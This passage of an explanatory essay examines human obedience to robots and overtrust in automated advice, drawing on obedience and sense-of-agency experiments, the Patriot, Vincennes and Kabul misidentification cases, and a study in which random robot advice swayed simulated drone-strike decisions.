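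In each group, 18 of the 20 people pressed all ten switches. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that the two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth. Maj believes this is the first study to show people willing to harm another human because a robot tells them to.

The identical results don't prove that the robot had as much authority as the professor. With only 20 people in each group, the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Nearly everyone completes the short procedure whoever gives the orders, which also makes a difference hard to detect. But a gap as large as the one in Manitoba would probably have shown up. The studies used different robots and tasks, in different countries and decades, so nobody can say why people obeyed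 the Polish robot more often.

As in Manitoba, humans directed everything the robot did. Psychologists recruited the participants and wrote the robot's script. The old objection that people trust a university to keep everyone safe also applies here, perhaps more strongly when a robot gives the orders.

### How psychologists measure the feeling of having acted

Milgram thought that people who obey stop feeling responsible for what they do. To test whether orders have this kind of effect, Emilie Caspar and her colleagues study the sense of agency, the experience of causing an action and its results. Asking people about it directly is unreliable because they like to take credit for good results and disown bad ones.

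Caspar's team uses an effect called intentional binding. A person presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. People judge the delay to be shorter when they chose to press than when something made them move, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain area that controls the hand. Researchers therefore treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. The participants don't know this, so they have no reason to distort their answers.

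*The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) summarises how the team first applied this to orders, in a 2016 study of civilians. Two volunteers took turns as "agent" and "victim". In one condition, the agent could choose whether to give the victim a painful shock in return for more money. In the other, the experimenter told the agent whether to give the shock. In one of the experiments, agents estimated the delay at an average of 367 milliseconds when they chose freely and 426 milliseconds when they followed orders.

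The effect was moderate (d<sub>z</sub> = 0.63), meaning the average difference between a person's two estimates was 0.63 times the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 74 percent of people would give a longer estimate under orders, and about 26 percent would not.

These shocks were real, unlike Milgram's. Each agent could see the victim's hand twitch, and both people knew how the shocks felt, so no agent could have continued because he thought the shocks were fake. But the victims had agreed to the shocks and helped set their strength, so giving one was a much smaller wrong than the one Milgram's teachers seemed to be committing.

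### Cadets, privates and officers

The 2020 paper extends the method to soldiers. For the first study, Caspar and colleagues recruited 80 men, half first-year cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy and half civilian students, and analysed the results of 77. Some participants received orders from an army captain in uniform and the others from a scientist in civilian clothes. A second study compared first-year cadets with privates and with senior cadets, who had about five years of officer training and had reached the rank of lieutenant.

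The researchers also recorded the N1, an electrical response in the brain that occurs about a tenth of a second after a sound. They take a smaller N1 to mean that the brain is processing the result of the action less fully.

| Group | Estimated delay under orders, compared with free choice | N1 response to the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian students (39) | Longer (d = 0.61) | Smaller under orders |
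| First-year cadets (38 and 28, in two studies) | No reliable difference | Smaller under orders |
| Privates (27) | No reliable difference | Low in both conditions |
| Senior cadets (30) | Longer (d = 0.60) | High in both conditions |

Being told what to do affected this measure, but it made no measurable difference whether the uniformed captain or the scientist gave the orders.

Caspar and colleagues conclude that first-year cadets and privates have a weak sense of agency even when they choose freely, and that officer training reverses this. The estimated delays support these conclusions less firmly than they seem to. Before comparing the groups, the researchers subtracted each person's own average from his estimates. This removes differences in how people use the scale, but it also removes much of any overall difference in agency between people. A man whose estimates are the same with and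 without orders will tend to score near zero in both conditions, whether his sense of agency is always weak or always strong. We can be more confident that orders made little difference to the cadets' and privates' sense of agency than that it was weak to begin with.

The officers' estimates grew longer under orders, much as the civilians' did, and did not then differ reliably from any other group's. Officer training may strengthen the sense of agency in free decisions, but on this measure it did not preserve it under orders. The N1 results are more favorable to the training, because the senior cadets' brains responded strongly to the tone in both conditions. But the senior cadets also had university degrees, which the privates did not need, and education can affect the N1.

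Because the study compared different people at one point in time, it can't show that training caused the differences. Caspar and colleagues checked whether cadets with a strong sense of agency were more likely to stay, which could also explain the differences. They found that the first-year cadets who stayed had shown a weaker sense of agency than those who left.

Hardly anyone in the study disobeyed, so it could not test whether a stronger sense of agency helps soldiers to refuse. In a later brain-imaging study of refusal, *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, officer cadets showed a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed an order, even when they did so to help someone. The researchers suggest that disobeying is a more complex decision for cadets and that they don't take full authorship of it.

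### The dispute over intentional binding

This assumes that a shorter estimate reflects a stronger sense of agency. It may instead reflect how strongly a person sees one event as the cause of another. In the 2020 study, agents heard an instruction before they pressed the key under orders, but not when they chose freely. They could have seen the instruction, rather than their own key press, as the start of the chain of events. Caspar and colleagues respond that earlier experiments used a spoken instruction in both conditions and still found the effect.

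The number of options might also explain the effect, since an agent under orders has one permitted key and a free agent has two. Caspar and colleagues point out that this was true for every group, but only civilians and senior cadets gave longer estimates under orders. The number of keys is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although soldiers may react differently from civilians to having fewer options.

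Binding, an implicit measure of the sense of agency, often disagrees with what people say. *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* found that people reported less control when they obeyed orders, whether the result was good or bad. Under orders, however, binding indicated more agency when the result was good than when it was bad. The researchers concluded that the two measures involve different mental processes.

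The felt delay is therefore a poor measure of moral responsibility. A soldier may feel a longer gap between the key press and the tone and still fully accept the blame for the shock. The experiments suggest that orders change how people experience their own actions, as Milgram's theory requires, but they don't show that this change is why people obey.

### When AI advises a cadet

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, applied these measures to armed drones. Military cadets played drone operators on a battlefield and decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. They made one block of decisions without AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI. Only some of the decisions were morally difficult.

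The AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions in the difficult cases. They also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI than when they worked alone. The implicit measure again differed from their reports, showing a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult cases.

The cadets felt less responsible with the conservative AI as well as the aggressive one, so sharing a decision with a machine may be enough to make it feel less like one's own, even when the machine recommends restraint. If felt responsibility had fallen only with the aggressive AI, the cadets might have been blaming the machine for attacks they regretted. Feeling less responsible doesn't necessarily mean they made worse decisions, because someone who follows good advice can feel less responsible and still choose better.

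Advice from a human might have the same effect. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared robot and human advisers, though it measured decisions rather than felt responsibility. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a command-and-control simulation with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war, answering on a five-point scale. After their first answer, the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians.

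Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser (49 percent) changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser (48 percent). When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of these 30 cadets changed their answer again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answer.

The two rates are almost the same, but with groups this small the true rates could still be about 25 percentage points apart. No group answered the question again without advice, so we can't tell how many cadets would have changed their minds anyway, although the typical answer moved towards the advice. Wolff's doctoral thesis also found that AI and human advice influenced moral choices about equally. However, advice to choose the greater good had little effect in the thesis's first study, which makes the cadets' willingness to sacrifice civilians harder to generalise.

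### What a machine borrows from the organisation behind it

The actor and the robot in Manitoba both had the university's authority behind them and used the same prods to keep people at the same task. The robot kept only about half as many people working, so it matters who or what delivers the order, not only which institution is behind it.

Presenting a robot as an authority may make it less persuasive. At the University of Toronto, Shane Saunderson had a humanoid robot called Pepper suggest answers to 32 volunteers during attention and memory tests. The university's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* explains that Pepper played the researcher for some volunteers and a helper for others. Scientific American's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick* reports that more people changed their answers when Pepper acted as a fellow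 test-taker. The volunteers may not have accepted a robot as a legitimate authority. Pepper only made suggestions, though, and people might react differently to a direct order.

An organisation's prestige may affect obedience less than one would expect. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) ran a shock experiment inside and outside a university, and presented it as science to some participants and as marketing to others. Neither change significantly affected obedience. This is evidence against the idea that people obey a robot experimenter simply because of the university's prestige. The robot's authority could still come from the people running the study, because a marketing study also has people who recruit the participants, set the task and expect them to finish it.

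To separate the robot's authority from the organisation's, researchers would need to have the same robot give the same order with and without an organisation behind it. The design project *Authoritative Robots* aims to create a robot that people obey without attributing its authority to any person or organisation. None of the obedience experiments described here achieved that.

*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* reports that in earlier simulated emergencies, many people followed a robot away from clearly marked exits and towards obvious danger, even after it had made mistakes. Because such emergencies are hard to stage, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues built a virtual-reality version. Participants first explore a building freely and learn that they may use any exit, so that they don't later follow the robot just because the study seems to require it. In the next building,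 the robot takes two wrong turns before a gunman attacks. It then tries to lead the participant towards the gunman and away from nearer exits. In a comparison condition, the robot switches itself off when the shooting starts, which shows what people do without its guidance.

People in a burning building may follow a robot because they think it knows the way out, but the participants in Manitoba didn't need a robot's knowledge to rename files. An operator whose software marks a truck as a rocket launcher may go along both because he believes the software has detected something he missed and because he knows his commanders installed it and expect him to use it. Rejecting the target can feel like defying the officer who put the software on his screen, even though the software itself has no rank.

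## Three fatal errors with people in charge: Iraq 2003, the Gulf 1988 and Kabul 2021

Official inquiries into mistaken attacks record what the people in charge saw, how long they had and why they fired. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US missile crew accepted a computer's wrong classification and shot down a British jet over Kuwait. In the Persian Gulf in 1988, the crew of a US warship shot down an airliner that the ship's radar had tracked correctly. In Kabul in 2021, Americans killed ten civilians with a remotely piloted drone after watching the target for hours. Only the Kabul attack used a drone, but the missile crew and the ship's officers had much the same job as a drone operator with a decision support system, because software gave them a picture of the target and they could fire or hold.

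### The Patriot crew and the Tornado

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe two firing modes in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024). In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threats, and a person decides whether to engage. In automatic mode, the system fires by itself unless a person stops it. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time.

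In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query to check whether the object was friendly, got no reply and launched a missile. The object was a Royal Air Force Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Both men on board died instantly. There was a human in the loop, because the crew launched the missile. That fits semi-automatic mode, which Kahn and colleagues say was in use in some of that year's Patriot accidents.

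The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, attributes the software's error to its broad criteria for identifying missiles. Patriot recognised missiles by their flight path and other features, including their failure to answer the query. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent.

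The query should have prevented this. Military aircraft carry an identification device that replies to such queries with a code. The battery's equipment for the encrypted code was working, but the Tornado's device had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's computer. The inquiry counted this omission as a contributing cause, though the Tornado couldn't have replied to the simpler query either if its whole device had lost power.

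The crew had little other information. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. It had about one minute to decide. If it had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the plane's flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew had practised on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. Waiting could also have killed them if the missile had been real.

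Practice with false alarms matters because even a very accurate classifier can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a battery tracks 10,000 objects, of which one is an enemy missile and the rest are friendly aircraft. The software always recognises the missile but mistakes one aircraft in a thousand for a missile. About 10 of its 11 alarms will be friendly aircraft. A crew that knows only that the software is right 99.9 percent of the time may fire at all 11.

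The legal scholar Coco (2023) points out in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* that the operators could have overridden the machine. He and many others treat the case as an example of automation bias. The crew did rely on the software too much, but they don't seem to have ignored evidence in front of them. The only other check they made appeared to confirm the software's answer, so they lacked the information they needed to judge whether to override it.

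John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army for decades, puts more of the blame on the organisation. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that people are poor at supervising an automatic system and stepping in at the right moment, and that a badly trained crew makes such a system fully automatic in practice. Kahn and colleagues report that in 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software poorly suited to the mission. By then, another Patriot crew had shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, and in a third incident an American pilot had mistaken a Patriot battery for an enemy one.

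The British inquiry didn't single out the Patriot crew, which had followed its rules for self-defence. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The inquiry made 12 recommendations. The RAF's commander also recommended testing every aircraft's identification device again after take-off and modifying the Tornado so that the cockpit warning would show every kind of failure. These changes make it less likely that a friendly aircraft will fly without an identification signal, but they don't help a Patriot crew that encounters one. To address that problem, the British could only send their findings to the Americans and follow up.

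### What Aegis displayed on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with fighter jets. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the Airbus and killed all 290 people on board.

The Vincennes had a combat system called Aegis, which links a ship's radar, computers and weapons. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but that the crew did not seem to recognise this. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) state that the crew rejected the correct identification, and use the case to show the harm that algorithm aversion can do.

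The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of this. Aegis measured the aircraft's height, speed and course correctly, but it did not identify it as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis had never been advertised as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. Human operators classified the Airbus. Following standing orders for all aircraft coming out of Iran, one marked it "unknown, assumed enemy", and about three minutes later another tagged it as an F-14, an American-built fighter that Iran also flew.

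The ship's computers recorded the radar data and many of the operators' actions, so Fogarty's team could compare these records with what the crew reported.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or recalled by crew members |
|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | None, apart from the labels that operators entered | Iranian F-14 |
| Identification code | Mode III, 6760, throughout; never Mode II | Mode II, 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
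| Height at 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet |
| Height around the time of firing | Over 12,000 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed around the time of firing | About 380 knots | 445 knots |

The recorded data were consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one, because any aircraft can send a Mode III code and a fighter can also climb. The investigators couldn't recover what the captain and his closest advisers had called up on their consoles, so the table shows the data the system held rather than everything they saw.

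The false F-14 code came from a confusing, separate readout that picked up replies from one particular area. When the man in charge of identifying aircraft selected the Airbus over Bandar Abbas, the readout was set to that area and did not follow the plane as it flew away. He left it there for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground probably answered, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried its signal to the ship. He thought the reply came from the Airbus and announced an F-14. The crew therefore trusted one display, which it had misread, and overlooked another that was correct.

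The crew read the height correctly for most of the flight. The ship's radio warnings to the aircraft gave it as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. In the last half minute or so before the decision to fire, the petty officer who tracked the air picture began calling out that the plane was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. Navy medical experts thought he had become convinced it was an F-14 and, under stress, unconsciously changed the data to fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The inquiry also considered the simpler explanation that he had read out the distance, which really was falling, and others took it for the height. One controller remembered a height of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's height about half a minute after the missile hit it, as it fell into the sea.

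The captain, Will Rogers, knew of the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and spent much of that time on the gun battle. The large screens in front of him could not show how the aircraft's height was changing, so he relied on his air-warfare officer, who could have checked it on his own console but did not. The officer's mistake was trusting his colleagues too much, not distrusting the machine. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he reacted to people he had worked with and found reliable.

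Several people could have stopped the attack. Rogers held his fire when the plane reached 20 nautical miles, the distance at which he had first planned to shoot. One officer stood up and said that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this, and the attack went ahead. The regional commander agreed to the attack but had no way to verify the identification in time. On the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members concluded from similar data that the plane was a passenger flight, and their captain judged it no threat to his ship. The Sides wasn't in the gun battle, and the plane wasn't heading for it, which made it easier to stay calm. The inquiry's timeline includes no message telling Rogers what they thought.

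Some of the evidence Rogers counted against the plane was weak. The plane did not answer the warnings, but investigators thought its pilot, busy with the climb and air traffic control, was probably not listening to the emergency frequency. It was over three miles from the centre of its air corridor, but the corridor was 20 miles wide. Ten airline flights were scheduled from Bandar Abbas that day, whereas Iranian F-14s had flown one patrol a day in the previous week. The man who identified the aircraft had checked the timetable, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late.

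Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who ran US Central Command, wrote that the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably wasn't, and that the crew would still have treated the plane as a possible attacker without the F-14 label. His argument defends Rogers but weakens the case for calling this human control. If correcting the plane's type and height would have changed nothing, the standing assumption that aircraft from Iran were hostile had largely determined the outcome in advance.

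Fogarty found no negligence and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Crowe gave Iran most of the blame, but he was not a detached judge, because his own first public account had been wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had described a plane diving outside its normal corridor. The US Department of Defense ordered an administrative censure withdrawn, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that nobody faced discipline. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

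### The white Corolla in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. US intelligence then warned of another attack, possibly with a white Toyota Corolla. Three days later, the US military used drones to follow a white Corolla through the city for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US aid organisation. When he got home, the military fired a missile at the car and killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

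Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, presented the official findings in November 2021. He found no violation of the law of war and called the strike an honest mistake. He attributed it to errors in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support existing beliefs. According to his findings, the mistake came from how people read the intelligence and the video rather than from a software recommendation.

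Ahmadi's movements looked suspicious only because the people watching him already suspected him. He stopped at a building they linked to the Islamic State and loaded the car with containers that they thought held explosives. The New York Times later found that the containers held water. He was driving a Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul, and an aid worker has as much reason as a bomber to make several stops and carry heavy things.

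No amount of evidence like this should have changed anyone's mind. Suppose the analysts first put the chance that the car is a bomber's at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. They then watch the driver do ten things that an aid worker is just as likely to do as a bomber. The odds should stay at 1 to 99. But if the analysts treat each action as twice as likely for a bomber, they double the odds ten times, which multiplies them by 1,024. They end up about 91 percent certain that he is a bomber without having learned anything. Longer surveillance makes this worse, because it gives them more ordinary behaviour to misinterpret.

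Drone video makes this easy because it shows from above that a man is lifting a container, but not what is in it or what he says to his colleagues, so the viewer has to fill in the rest. The same belief also affects what people notice, since those who expect a bomber have less reason to look for children. Said reported that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but that the child was easy to miss unless one was looking.

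The strike team's commander could have called off the attack, and his team had far longer to think than the Patriot crew or Rogers. Said recommended giving someone on such teams the job of challenging the others' conclusions. In December 2021, the Pentagon announced that it would not punish anyone.

### Comparing the errors

The Patriot crew followed a machine that was wrong, the Vincennes crew misread or overlooked equipment that was mostly right, and the team in Kabul made its mistake without machine advice. No general advice to trust machines more, or less, would have prevented all three errors. More scepticism about the software might have saved the Tornado, but Flight 655 might have survived if Rogers had relied on Aegis alone, as Fogarty noted. In Kabul, advice from a machine could have helped or made matters worse, depending on whether the machine had learned from the same mistaken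 beliefs.

More time alone would not have prevented all three errors either. The software would probably have reclassified the Tornado after a longer wait. But on the Vincennes, the reports became less accurate as the plane came closer, and in Kabul the analysts grew more certain over the extra hours. Time helps when it brings new information that could prove people wrong and someone is willing to act on it.

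These cases also differ from Milgram's experiments, in which many obedient volunteers feared that they were hurting an innocent man and continued anyway. According to the inquiries, the people in these cases believed that they were attacking an enemy. They had no moral objection to overcome, so a right to refuse an order they thought wrong would have helped them little. The officer who came closest to objecting suggested only that the aircraft might be commercial.

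We can't tell from these cases how often people make such mistakes. An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of decisions, and the three inquiries give us only one error each. We know about these errors because people died and officials investigated, but there is usually no inquiry when an operator correctly overrules a machine. Coco recalls a rare exception, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 correctly decided that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. We can't estimate the rate from his case either.

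In the month before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, US ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times, according to the US Department of Defense's inquiry. Two of those challenges were to commercial flights. To learn how often crews misread their screens, investigators would have to examine the recordings of those encounters as closely as they examined the last seven minutes of Flight 655. They would also need to examine attacks on real enemies, because a crew that reports the wrong height and then shoots down a hostile fighter has made the same mistake, and nobody has much reason to look for it.

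## Simulated drone strikes with random machine advice

Experiments can measure error rates, which inquiries can't, because the researchers know the right answer and count every decision, including the correct ones. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 558 people to decide whether a drone should fire a missile at buildings that held either enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion on each decision, but the participants did not know that its advice was random.

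### The task

The first experiment had 135 undergraduate participants. The researchers began by showing them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so that participants could not treat never firing as the safe choice.

In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey aerial pictures, one after another, for 650 milliseconds each. Four had a check mark for enemies, and four had a tilde for civilians. One of the pictures then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember the symbol. They could take as long as they liked to answer, and they rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The robot then gave its opinion, and participants identified the target and rated their confidence again. After one more comment from the robot, they either fired or withdrew.

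The robot disagreed with the participant's first identification in half of the trials, whether or not that identification was correct. At the start, the robot had told participants that it could process images of this kind but might be wrong, and that the decisions were theirs. Participants did not find out during the session whether their answers were right.

The robot was a life-size humanoid in the room for 66 of the students and a projection of the same robot for the other 69. The second experiment repeated the task online with 423 American adults and three virtual robots: the humanoid, a talking machine with cameras and no human features, and the same machine, which only displayed its answer in a text box during the trials.

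### How often people changed their answers

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept the identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Fired or withdrew contrary to the first identification when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
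| Second identification correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The last row covers only the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed. Because people almost always kept their answers when it agreed, their accuracy over all 12 trials fell about half as much, from 72 to roughly 63 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to roughly 53 percent in the second. UC Merced's own account, *Study* (2024), reports that final choices fell to about 50 percent without mentioning that this figure covers only the trials with disagreement.

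The paper's two-thirds figure is a share of decisions, though the university also describes it as the share of people who let the robot change their minds. Everyone may have switched in four out of six disagreements, or two-thirds of the participants may have switched every time and the rest never. An armed force could try to screen out people who always switch, but this would do little if everyone switches some of the time.

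The robot also did harm when it agreed with people's first answers. Its advice was random, so people who kept those answers were still wrong about as often as before, but their confidence rose by an average of 16 points in both experiments. An operator who feels more confident after the robot agrees has less reason to check again.

The robot's physical presence made no significant difference, but the estimate is very imprecise. Having the robot in the room could have made the effect of a disagreement on the odds of switching anywhere from a quarter as large to three times as large. Human likeness had a small effect. People changed their identification in 67.9 percent of cases when the humanoid disagreed, 68.9 percent when the talking machine did and 65.1 percent when the disagreement appeared in a text box. The text box is the most relevant to drones because it is closest to what an operator's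 software displays, and it was nearly as influential as the humanoid.

### Right answers abandoned and wrong answers corrected

The overall rate of switching doesn't show how much damage the advice did, because changing a wrong answer helps. Let *a* be the share of first answers that were right, *c* the share of right answers that people then abandoned, and *w* the share of wrong answers that they corrected. With only two possible answers, anyone who abandons a wrong one ends up with the right one. So when the robot disagrees:

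share of answers changed = *ac* + (1 − *a*)*w*

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 2*ac* − *a*, which gives *c* and then *w*. In Experiment 1, *c* is about 53 percent and *w* is about 72 percent. Out of 1,000 disagreements, people started with 721 right answers and gave up 383 of them. They also corrected 200 of their 279 wrong answers, which left 538 right.

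People gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, so they had some sense of when they were wrong. But they started with far more right answers than wrong ones. To keep their accuracy from falling, they would have had to switch away from wrong answers about 2.6 times as often as from right ones, and they did so only 1.35 times as often. If they had ignored the robot, they would have kept all 721 right answers.

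*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) used a different task. People switched in 48 percent of cases when they were wrong and the AI was right, and in 34 percent when they were right and the AI was wrong. This 14-point gap is a little smaller than the 19-point gap in Experiment 1. The students with the robot were no worse at sensing their own errors, but they switched much more often overall.

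Experiment 2's figures are less consistent than Experiment 1's, where the regression and the averages agree almost exactly. For Experiment 2, the same algebra gives about 70 percent for *c* and 62 percent for *w*, which would mean that people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. But Holbrook and colleagues' regression puts the odds of changing an answer about twice as high when the answer was wrong (a coefficient of 0.74, and e to the power of 0.74 is 2.1). If the regression is correct, and people changed 67.3 percent of their answers, then *c* was about 62 percent, *w* about 77 percent and final accuracy about 52 percent, not 41.3.

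The discrepancy is unlikely to arise from the initial accuracy of 65.0 percent covering all trials, including those in which the robot agreed. For that to explain it, people would have to have been right at first in more than 75 percent of the trials where the robot disagreed. The pictures came in random order, so chance is very unlikely to have produced such a gap over some 2,500 disagreements. Another possible explanation is that the regression allows for differences between people, so the averages could differ from its estimates if a group of people were often wrong and seldom switched. One of the published figures may also be a mistake. Holbrook and colleagues have posted their data, so someone could check. Until then, Experiment 1 is the better guide to how much accuracy people lose by following random advice.

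### When switching is rational

Changing your mind because someone disagrees with you isn't a mistake in itself. Suppose a participant is right with probability *p* and the robot with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the robot is

*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

This is more than one half whenever *q* is greater than *p*. So if both kinds of error are equally bad, people should switch when they believe the robot is more likely to be right than they are.

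| How often the robot is right | Chance it is right in a disagreement, if the participant is right 72% of the time | The same, if the participant is guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random, as in the experiments) | 28% | 50% |
| 60% | 37% | 60% |
| 80% | 61% | 80% |
| 90% | 78% | 90% |

The value of *p* varies from trial to trial, because people remember some pictures better than others. Participants behaved roughly as the rule recommends. In Experiment 1, initial confidence averaged 66 among those who kept their answer after a disagreement and 49 among those who switched. The scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so these numbers aren't probabilities, but people did tend to keep the answers they were surer of.

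Participants also believed that the robot was better at the task than they were. In Experiment 2, they rated ability on a scale from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect), giving the robot an average of 3.78, close to "good", and themselves 2.85, slightly below "fair". Switching is often the right decision for someone who believes this, so the error may be in what people believed about the robot rather than in how they acted on that belief.

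Participants could reasonably have held that belief. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred that a robot which disagreed half the time was faulty, but a participant who thinks she is guessing should expect even a perfect robot to disagree that often. A participant who is right 72 percent of the time, and believes the robot is right 80 percent of the time, should expect four or five disagreements in 12 trials. She would see six or more about a quarter of the time, so six disagreements are weak evidence against such a robot. Participants also had no test record to go by, the researchers had introduced the robot as a partner, and it had agreed with participants in the practice trial.

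Military operators are in a similar position when a commander gives them software without telling them how often it errs. Colin Holbrook, quoted by UC Merced, recommends "a healthy skepticism about AI". That would have helped his participants, but it would harm people whose software is right 90 percent of the time, because the software would be right in 78 percent of the cases where it disagreed with them and they kept their own answer.

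The rule also changes when one error is worse than the other. If killing civilians by mistake is four times as bad as letting an enemy go, an operator should fire only when the chance that the target is an enemy exceeds 80 percent. Suppose the operator is right 72 percent of the time and the software is right 80 percent of the time. If the operator sees civilians but the software labels the target an enemy, that chance is 61 percent, so the operator should accept the software's label but still hold fire. If both identify an enemy, the chance is 91 percent and the operator may fire.

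The participants leaned towards holding fire, although the researchers had told them that sparing an enemy would also lead to deaths. The odds that they would act against their first identification were more than twice as high when they had first identified enemies rather than civilians. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people may be less susceptible to bad advice to kill than to bad advice to hold back.

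### Belief in the robot's competence

Holbrook and colleagues asked whether people switched because they thought the robot was good at the task or because they deferred to it as an authority. After the trials, participants rated the robot on several five-point scales, such as incompetent to competent. In both experiments, those who thought it more intelligent switched more often when it disagreed and gained more confidence when it agreed. In Experiment 2, participants also switched more often the better they thought the robot was at the task compared with themselves. The researchers conclude that people switched because they trusted its competence, "rather than (or in addition to)" having other motives to conform.

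The words in brackets matter because the ratings came after the decisions. Someone who has given in to a robot six times may call it intelligent to make sense of having done so. The researchers did not vary the robot's apparent competence or measure deference separately, so the two motives could have operated together.

In Experiment 1, participants who switched to the robot's answer were on average no more confident in it (48.4) than in their original answer (48.9), and in Experiment 2 their confidence rose by only four points. If they had been guessing and thought the robot was right 80 percent of the time, they should have felt much surer of the new answer. Either they thought the robot was only slightly better than themselves, or some of them went along with it without being convinced, in which case obedience could also explain some of the switching.

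A machine that is competent at one task may not be competent at another. When Tossell and colleagues asked US cadets to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives, some accepted that the robot might have good information but rejected its moral judgment. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Cadets who followed its advice anyway gave their own reasons, such as that fewer deaths were better. A machine is a more natural judge of whether a picture had a check mark on it, which may be why a text box did almost as well as a humanoid.

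### What changes with soldiers and a visible target

Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats. It tested memory for a symbol that had disappeared, so participants could not check whether they or the machine was right. A drone operator can often zoom in, wait or ask an analyst. The participants were also untrained civilians who faced no threat and whose decisions put no lives at risk. West Point cadets, for example, changed their answers less often when they received machine advice in a different identification task.

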